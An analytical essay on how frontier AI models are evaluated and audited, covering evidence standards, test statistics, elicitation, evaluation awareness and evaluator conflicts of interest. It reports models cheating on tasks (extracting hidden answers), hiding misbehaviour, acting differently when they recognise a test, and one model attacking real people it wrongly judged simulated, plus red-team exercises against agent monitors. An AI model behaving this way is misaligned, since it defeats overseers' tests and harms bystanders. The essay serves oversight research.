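The FDA's ten-month review of a drug follows years of trials, many of which the agency helped to plan. An AI authority could also do much of its work in advance, which would matter because a frontier developer is unlikely to accept a ten-month review and the model would be obsolete by the end of it. The authority could agree on tests with the developer before training finished, place staff inside the company, and examine early versions of the model. The final decision might then take a few weeks without being rushed. Embedded evaluators with employee-like access would be valuable for this early work, even if they never signed an approval themselves.

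The authority would need a rule for what happens when it misses a review deadline. If the FDA misses one, the drug stays off the market and the agency gets some bad publicity, which still seems to have been enough pressure to change its behaviour. A law that automatically allowed a developer to release its model after, say, 30 days would put reviewers under much more pressure, especially if the developer could delay answering their questions. Pausing the deadline until the developer answered would be safer.

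Relying on fees would be riskier for an AI authority than it is for the FDA. The FDA collects fees from hundreds of companies, so it can displease any one of them without risking much of its funding. If five developers supplied most of an AI authority's budget, it would depend heavily on each one. Congress could reduce the risk by taxing developers and funding the authority separately, though it would then have to resist cutting the authority's budget whenever developers complained.

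The lesson of Vioxx is that the authority should be able to act after approval, by ordering new tests, tighter safeguards or withdrawal. Such orders could take effect faster than any drug recall if the model runs on the developer's own computers, but they would be nearly useless if the developer had published the model's weights, because nobody can recall every copy. Approval before release, and the accuracy of that decision, therefore matter more for models with published weights.

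It would also help if a second public body could disagree with the authority, as Medicare did over Aduhelm. Government departments buy frontier models, and could refuse one that the authority had approved on weak evidence. A refusal wouldn't protect the public from private users of the model, but people would know that officials who had seen the evidence disagreed about it.

The standard of evidence is the hardest part of drug regulation to copy. The FDA can ask whether a drug beat a placebo in a well-designed trial, and statisticians broadly agree on what counts as an answer. No comparable trial exists for whether a model would evade human control, and a model may behave differently if its inputs look like a test. An authority with legal power would get more evidence than METR can obtain today, but its officials still wouldn't know how much evidence is enough to approve a model.

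## The case for evaluators who report findings without certifying safety

If nobody knows how much evidence is enough to approve a model, a public authority's signature may be worth no more than a private one. Some people in the field conclude that evaluators shouldn't sign approvals and should instead publish what they tested and what they found. The developer would decide whether to deploy the model, and would take the blame if it did harm.

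Cotra comes closest to this view. She thinks outsiders should aim to verify developers' commitments and audit their compliance, but that the field isn't ready. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute. When a model scores well on a test of whether it behaves as intended, outsiders can't easily tell whether training only taught it to game the test. She wants the evidence made public because the field can't develop safety standards if it relies on opaque judgment.

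Evaluators who don't certify safety can still be useful, because proving that a safeguard has a vulnerability takes much less evidence than proving that it has none. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. In a later three-week exercise at OpenAI, someone from METR worked with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR reports that the testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. They could report these without deciding how much risk was acceptable.

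### Limits that evaluators state themselves

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI research. METR warned in a footnote that nobody should interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", though readers could easily take the conclusion for clearance. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the text, and the company could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would only check for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions after their review.

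METR has been similarly cautious about other models. In November, METR (2026) said it was uncertain about Claude Mythos 5.2, though it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. A year earlier, in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR warned of possible "other paths to risk that we have not covered". *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR also treats its evaluations partly as pilots of how outside evaluation might work.

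The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is just as careful. When it used an automated monitor to count models' attempts to cheat on its tests, it told readers to treat the totals as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI also explained in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

Evaluators have good technical reasons for this caution, although a cynic could attribute all of it to legal advice, since an evaluator that promises little is hard to sue.

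### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a model has the same small probability, *p*, of failing each time someone tests it, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a perfect score, statisticians often set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result, called the rule of three, means that an evaluator who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

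If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about one in a thousand. A model that failed that often would still have a 5% chance of passing every trial. Much rarer failures would usually go undetected, but they could still happen often once millions of people used the model.

| True failure rate | Chance of 3,000 clean trials | Expected failures in a million uses |
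|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |

An evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million. That might be feasible for short questions that a computer can grade, but not for tasks that take an AI agent a day.

The trials also have to be independent. If an evaluator runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 3,000 runs count as only 30 trials, and the limit is about 10%.

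Even from a million independent trials, an evaluator would learn only about cases like those it tested. Criminals look for prompts that work, and can keep trying, rather than picking them at random from a list of test questions. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of getting past a filter, someone who makes a thousand attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Certifiers in other industries also can't confirm very low failure rates by testing alone, but they have other evidence. American aviation rules expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No one can fly a prototype for the three billion hours needed to check this, so engineers calculate the figure from what they know about each part and its backups. Evaluators of AI models can try something similar with layers of protection. If a filter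 misses 1% of attacks and a separate monitor also misses 1%, together they might miss only one in 10,000. But this assumes that the two fail independently, and an attack that gets past the filter may well get past the monitor too.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

Evaluators can fall short at elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. A model may fail a hacking test because it can't hack, or because the tester gave it poor tools, confusing instructions or too little computing time. Criminals who spend months with the same model might get better results. Judging whether a model is safe requires knowing the most it can do, and a test gives only a lower bound on that.

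Testers can narrow the gap by giving the model better tools and switching off its safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without guardrails and access to the model's raw reasoning. But this doesn't help much if the tests are too easy. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, and METR concluded that it couldn't set an upper limit without writing more hard tasks.

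GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR was trying to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task, judged by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

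| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That may have been a sensible judgment, but a certifier would have had to risk its licence or its assets to make it.

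### Limits of time and access

METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for its September evaluation. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR called this a preliminary assessment.

Evaluators also have to publish conclusions that are already out of date. METR published its summary on Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but the observations in it were from September 23. METR learned much more about Anthropic's internal use of AI between those dates, so it referred readers to a newer assessment.

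Evaluators' access is improving. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, though Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

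Developers have some reason to be cautious about sharing more. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information, but an evaluator with access to several developers' secrets would be a much more attractive target.

### Models that recognise a test

Better access may not solve the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work. The report also describes a test in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators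 were reading it.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal workings to look for cases where this suspicion affected its behaviour. The audit found signs of this in 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company said little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

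One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The researcher did the work in a couple of days, tested a single environment, and calls the results very tentative.

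Suspecting that a situation is simulated might also make a model behave worse. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one and just add a safety margin.

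This weakens the rule of three further. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, 3,000 clean trials may be little evidence of how it behaves when it treats a situation as real. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but models are getting better at detecting tests.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated and hid its misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since they could have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that testing before release can't establish whether a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour better, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. A certifier would normally count fewer failures in a model's favour, but here it might not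 know whether it should.

### What a reporting evaluator would answer for

An evaluator that certifies nothing would still be accountable for its report. "We ran 3,000 trials and saw no failures" is a claim that a second evaluator could check, if the developer allowed it. Inventing the trials could be fraud. "This model is safe to deploy" is much harder to check, so it is harder to hold anyone responsible for saying it.

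The developer is a reasonable party to blame for a bad decision to deploy. It knows the most about the model, can delay the release, and usually has far more money than the evaluator. The weakness of leaving the decision to the developer is that it also has the most to gain from deploying, and a report won't stop it from doing so.

A public authority could make the decision instead, using evaluators' reports as evidence, though it would face the same technical problems. The licensing proposed in the FRONTIER Act is harder to reconcile with evaluators reporting findings without certifying safety, because an IVO would have to sign an opinion on whether a developer's precautions were adequate. An evaluator that thought nobody could honestly give a favourable opinion would have to refuse, and the work might go to a less scrupulous evaluator.

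### Protecting people who test in good faith

Evaluators who only report findings still need some legal protection. Developers' terms of service often forbid bypassing safeguards, which many safety tests require. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main US hacking law for good-faith security research. But companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives instructions for making a poison.

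Evaluators inside companies want protection too. In their September letter, the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum asked for robust safeguards against interference from the companies they evaluate, and for evaluators to be free to publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. A promise that covered only outside researchers wouldn't have helped METR with GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement. A law to protect evaluators in that position would have to let them publish conclusions about risk whatever their contract said, while keeping trade secrets confidential.

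A safe harbour for researchers is very different from the immunity that the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs. Suppose a researcher gets past a model's filters and publishes the result, and the developer sues. A safe harbour would protect the researcher, and the public would benefit from knowing about the flaw. But if an IVO carelessly approved the same filters and criminals used the model to kill someone, immunity would protect the IVO from a lawsuit by the victim's family.

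The safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues recommend would cover auditing as well as research, so a broadly worded version might also block claims by victims. An evaluator that only reports findings has less need of protection from such claims, which is a practical advantage. Someone who relied on a careless report could still sue it, but it would not have told anyone that the model was safe.

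### Grading how much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues accept many of these limits but think evaluators can offer some assurance without certifying safety. Accountants already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, depending on how thoroughly they have checked. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, the auditor sees more, takes less on trust, and can make stronger claims.

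| Level | Time and access | Example of what the auditor could claim | What it could still miss | When the paper expected it to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; access to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Already feasible in January 2026 |
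| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; extensive documents, staff interviews and some access to how models work | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas it didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
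| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The paper very roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

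In January, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level of current practice, and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach it. METR's later tests of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 also look like AAL-1, since they were short and relied heavily on what the company told METR. The embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the access that AAL-2 requires. But an AAL-2 auditor would also reproduce some of the company's tests, confirm that the model it examined was the one in use, and hold an accreditation that nobody yet offers. Practice in late 2026 therefore seems to be at AAL-1, with a few projects moving towards AAL-2 on particular topics.

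The levels would help hold auditors accountable by making clear how much each one promised to check. An auditor that missed a secret training run would have a good defence at AAL-1 but would have to explain the failure at AAL-3. The levels also discourage auditors from judging a whole company by its best-safeguarded product, since a developer might guard its public chatbot well while its own staff used a more capable model with fewer safeguards.

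But the levels mostly measure how confident an auditor can be that it has seen everything and that nobody has lied to it, and don't measure whether anyone knows how to test for the danger. According to the paper, even an AAL-3 auditor could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques. An AAL-4 auditor might prove that a developer had disclosed every model it trained and still not know whether those models would behave well outside a test.

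The claims in the table are findings about particular tests, procedures and promises, and none of them amounts to "safe to deploy" either. Evaluators who refuse to certify safety could therefore sign most of them. The disagreement is over whether giving these findings an official-sounding grade would inform or mislead readers.

### Will readers take any favourable report for a certificate?

Experience in finance suggests that people may treat an evaluator's report as a guarantee of safety even if the evaluator doesn't certify it. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, in which the public believes an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors see their job as much more modest. Credit rating agencies likewise described their ratings as opinions, yet many investors and some regulators treated a high rating as permission to buy.

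Something similar may be happening with AI. In September, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators such as METR, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company couldn't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A bank supervisor can call on a regulator with legal powers, so the comparison makes METR's reports sound more like official approval than they are.

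The way developers publish the findings doesn't help. METR's summaries on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 first appeared in Anthropic's system cards, which describe its new models. Anthropic could review and edit the text, though METR approved the final version. Most customers will probably notice that an independent evaluator examined the model, but few will read the caveats.

The objection is a good reason to distrust disclaimers, but it does little to support certificates. If people read too much into a report that lists its own limits, they will probably read at least as much into a certificate, and they will have more reason to. Keeping favourable reports secret would be even worse, because the public would have to rely on the developer's account.

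Evaluators can reduce the confusion by putting the main limits next to the main finding, so that journalists are likely to quote both. "No failures in 3,000 trials, which can't rule out failures rarer than about one in a thousand" is harder to mistake for a guarantee than "no failures found". Legislators could also require developers that advertise an evaluation to state what it didn't cover, just as American drug companies must mention a medicine's risks when they advertise its benefits.

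## Does it matter that developers choose and pay their evaluators?

Developers usually choose their evaluators, whether the evaluators certify models or only report on them, and under the new audit laws developers will often pay them too. The laws' independence rules ban fees that depend on the result but let the company choose its own auditor. The best evidence on how this affects auditors comes from factories in western India.

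### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat made the state's more polluting factories hire an environmental auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

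Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another system on 473 factories over two years. About half of the factories, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover honest work and usually a small profit.
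- Engineers from independent colleges backchecked a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the backchecks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also rechecked some factories that had hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for soot and dust, with most readings just below it, but the engineers found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

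The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because of how the regulator punished offenders. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over. The size of the reduction is uncertain, since capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

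The trial can't show that changing who pays is enough, because every factory in the new system was subject to all the reforms. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. Auditors who were paid more could still invent readings. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work, which would weaken the incentive that backchecks give them to report accurately.

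### Why bond issuers pay for their own ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The first ratings appeared in 1909 in a book by John Moody, who graded railway bonds for investors. They had no legal role and relied mostly on public information, but *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that investors demanded a higher yield from a bond if Moody rated it worse than its price implied. Investors evidently could trust a rater who answered to them, even without government backing.

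In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds for ratings, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying for them. The four-year gap let researchers study the effects of the change.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved issuers about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974.

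S&P didn't switch to charging issuers at random, and it may have changed other practices at the same time. But its ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, which is hard to explain without a conflict of interest. The bias was still small compared with the bias in Gujarat, where many of the pollution auditors apparently didn't take the measurements at all. The two rating agencies, which were well known and had reputations to protect, inflated their ratings somewhat.

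### Shopping for a good rating

An issuer can get a good rating for a bad product even if every rating agency is honest. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an issuer that sees each agency's rating before deciding whether to pay for and publish it. Suppose each agency recognises a bad product 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* agencies rates it good is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

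| Agencies the issuer tries | Chance of at least one good rating for a bad product |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |

In ratings shopping, an issuer publishes only the good rating, and investors who take ratings at face value never learn about the others. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this makes two honest agencies worse for the market than one honest agency, but still better than one that inflates its ratings, so the result isn't a general argument for monopoly. They would make agencies disclose every rating an issuer requests.

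Hiding bad ratings does harm even when investors suspect it. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, assume that investors know issuers may be hiding bad ratings and pay less as a result. The published ratings are still less informative, so some money goes to the wrong projects. In their model, an issuer can hide a rating only if investors don't know that it exists.

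AI developers could shop in the same way, by letting three evaluators test a model in private and publishing only the most favourable report. METR's pilot in early 2026 let developers withdraw silently, so the public can't tell whether other developers took part and then left. The FRONTIER Act would make it harder to hide a finished report, because the evaluator would send it to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer could still interview several evaluators first and hire the one with the easiest tests.

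### The mortgage ratings

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that the Securities and Exchange Commission examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business, so an agency that upset one of them risked losing a lot of work. In April 2007 an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote in an email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

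The federal commission that investigated the financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Some of this was honest error. The agencies' models relied on data from years when house prices rarely fell across the whole country, and S&P's president told Congress that the company's data and assumptions had significantly underestimated what happened. But Bolton and colleagues cite other research showing that securities from the largest issuers did worse than those from small ones, which error alone doesn't easily explain.

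S&P agreed in February 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Department of Justice, 19 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's agreed in January 2017 to pay almost $864 million in a similar settlement. Neither admitted breaking the law. But S&P accepted in a statement of facts that it had decided when to update one of its rating models based partly on how the update would affect its business with issuers. This is more direct evidence of a conflict of interest than rating downgrades are.

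Congress came close to taking the choice of rating agency away from issuers. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. It would have created a board under the SEC to assign an agency to give each new structured security its first rating. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in December 2012 but never created the board.

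Critics of the board feared that rating agencies would have less reason to do good work if they got assignments regardless of its quality. The Gujarat trial suggests that paying for accuracy could address this, since auditors there had no control over their assignments but earned more for accurate readings. Paying rating agencies for accuracy would be much harder, because rechecking a pollution reading takes days, while a bond may take ten years to default.

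### The defence of issuer payment

Defenders of issuer-paid credit ratings say that issuers will only buy ratings that investors believe, so an agency that inflates its clients' ratings will eventually lose its business. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) concludes that issuer payment produces a stronger and less biased signal than investor payment or government ratings, despite the potential conflict of interest. It found that even among mortgage securities from the financial crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

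That is evidence that the agencies could rank securities, but not that the top-rated ones were as safe as buyers thought. For a frontier model, the level of risk matters more than the ranking, because knowing that one model is safer than another isn't enough to decide whether to release either.

A better argument for issuer payment is that investors can corrupt a rater too. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulators make some investors hold more capital against poorly rated bonds. An upgrade lets these investors earn the high yield without holding the extra capital, so they may want a generous rating as much as the issuer does.

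Customers of AI companies could also have a motive to prefer lenient evaluators. A bank that needs a favourable evaluation to satisfy its regulator before it uses a powerful model has little reason to want the strictest evaluator. Making customers pay for evaluations would therefore remove the developer's conflict of interest but might create another. It would also do little for people whom the model could harm but who buy nothing from the developer.

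### How developers select evaluators in 2026

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Mowshowitz calls them good picks and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to sign the agreements. Anthropic's promise in September to embed evaluators was also voluntary, and Gyges points out that the company could revoke METR's authority. In October, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. The history of auditing suggests that the answer depends less on the honesty of METR's staff than on whether Anthropic could replace them after a harsh report.

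Developers don't pay METR or Transluce, so these evaluators have no fee to lose, but they could lose access, which may matter more to them. Donors support an embedded evaluator largely because it can see things that outsiders can't, and it would have much less to offer donors if the developer didn't invite it back.

Some evidence suggests that this hasn't silenced METR. In May it publicly disputed Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was very low, and by October it had a team working inside the company. This is a single case, though, and excluding METR so soon after promising to embed it would have embarrassed Anthropic. A developer might find it easier to drop a little-known evaluator when there is less public attention.

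The donors may also have conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies funded the groups that assessed those companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI catastrophes.

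These two complaints suggest opposite biases. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer lenient evaluators, while one who expects a catastrophe might prefer alarming reports. Bak-Coleman objects to the funding structure and doesn't claim that a donor changed any particular finding. But someone who distrusts a report will have trouble ruling out either kind of influence, which is a good reason to want a different source of money.

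Staff moving between evaluators and developers is a more immediate problem. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Transluce, a member of the forum, founded and chairs it, according to its *Governance* page. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that AEF-1 includes a question about whether staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not about whether they recently left or are about to join. One person who assessed Anthropic for METR this autumn was discussing a job at Anthropic. METR disclosed this, but could still truthfully answer "no" to the standard's question.

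Individual evaluators' conflicts of interest are fairly easy to fix. The scientific journal *PNAS* makes authors disclose relevant interests from the previous 48 months, and evaluation organizations could require the same of their staff. They could also bar people from assessing a company they hope to join. A strict ban on former employees would have a bigger downside, because few other people know how a frontier developer works.

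Goodfire has a less obvious conflict. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and Goodfire now evaluates OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose this but wouldn't stop it from evaluating OpenAI. Any bias would probably make Goodfire too harsh, which is less dangerous to the public than leniency but still unfair to OpenAI.

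### Why a flat fee doesn't remove the conflict

The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, like the statutory rules, rejects any payment that depends on an evaluator's findings. This prevents a company from paying more for a favorable report, but the company can still hire a different evaluator next year if it dislikes the findings.

Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million a year, and the auditor hopes for a five-year renewal at the same fee. If the chance of renewal is 90% after a favourable report and 50% after a harsh one, a harsh report costs the auditor $2 million in expected revenue, even though the fee doesn't depend on the findings. These numbers are invented, but an auditor can tell which report is better for business without knowing the real ones.

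In 2008 the three largest credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge issuers of mortgage securities for their initial analysis whether or not the issuer used the rating. Bolton and colleagues find that upfront payment removes an agency's reason to inflate a single rating, but they concede that repeated dealings with the same issuer could bring it back. Upfront payment also doesn't stop issuers from shopping around for the best rating. And an agency that is paid whatever it finds may put less effort into its analysis, so Bolton and colleagues also want regulators to oversee agencies' methods.

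Frontier AI has so few developers that evaluators could be unusually eager for repeat business. If an evaluator has five possible clients and loses one, it has lost a fifth of its market, and the other four developers will probably hear why. An accountant who loses a client can look for another among thousands of companies.

### Other ways to choose and pay

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main pressure that remains |
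|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluation in 2026 | Developer | Often donors | Future access and jobs |
| Compliance audit with a flat fee | Developer | Developer | Renewal of the contract |
| Random assignment and a levy | Public body | All large developers, through a fund | Jobs, and little reward for hard work without backchecks |
| Long fixed term | Developer, once | Developer | Leniency attracts the next client |
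| Evaluation for an insurer | Insurer | Insurer, from premiums | Insurer wants to keep the developer's business |

Random assignment deals most directly with a developer's power to dismiss its evaluator. A public body could approve a pool of evaluators for each kind of danger and randomly assign one to each developer. It would have to exclude anyone who had recently worked for the company or held an investment in it, and it might let the developer object if an evaluator had poor security. Some fields have only a few qualified organisations, so sometimes only one might be eligible. Even then, the developer couldn't threaten to hire a more lenient evaluator.

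Randomly assigning evaluators anew each year would waste time, because an evaluator needs months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit complex work such as financial auditing. Assignments of two or three years might be reasonable for frontier AI, perhaps with several evaluators at each company so that one poor assignment would do less harm.

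A levy would cost developers little. At the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues give for a moderately thorough audit, two audits a year for each of five developers would cost about $10 million, or $2 million per developer. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, that is 0.04%. The fund should pay enough for proper work, and officials should be suspicious of low prices, which in Gujarat were a sign that something was wrong.

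Fixed terms are the easiest reform to adopt, since a developer could sign a contract tomorrow that it can't cancel or renew. This would prevent the developer from dismissing an evaluator partway through its work. But Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and the audits were still unreliable. An auditor that has to leave a client after a fixed term needs to find another, and a reputation for leniency helps it do so.

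An insurer could lose money from a bad evaluation, but it might still hire a lenient evaluator to keep a valuable client. The case of Egan-Jones suggests that a rater can be biased even when the people who would bear the losses pay it.

These arrangements would help little if the developer controlled what the evaluator examined. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. A randomly assigned evaluator could likewise write an honest report that misses whatever the audit's scope left out.

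### Could backchecks work for AI?

A model evaluation is in one respect easier to recheck than a factory's pollution audit. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and let a second evaluator repeat the test. If the first evaluator reported no failures in 3,000 trials and the second found 60 in 3,000 similar trials, someone should ask the first how it ran its trials.

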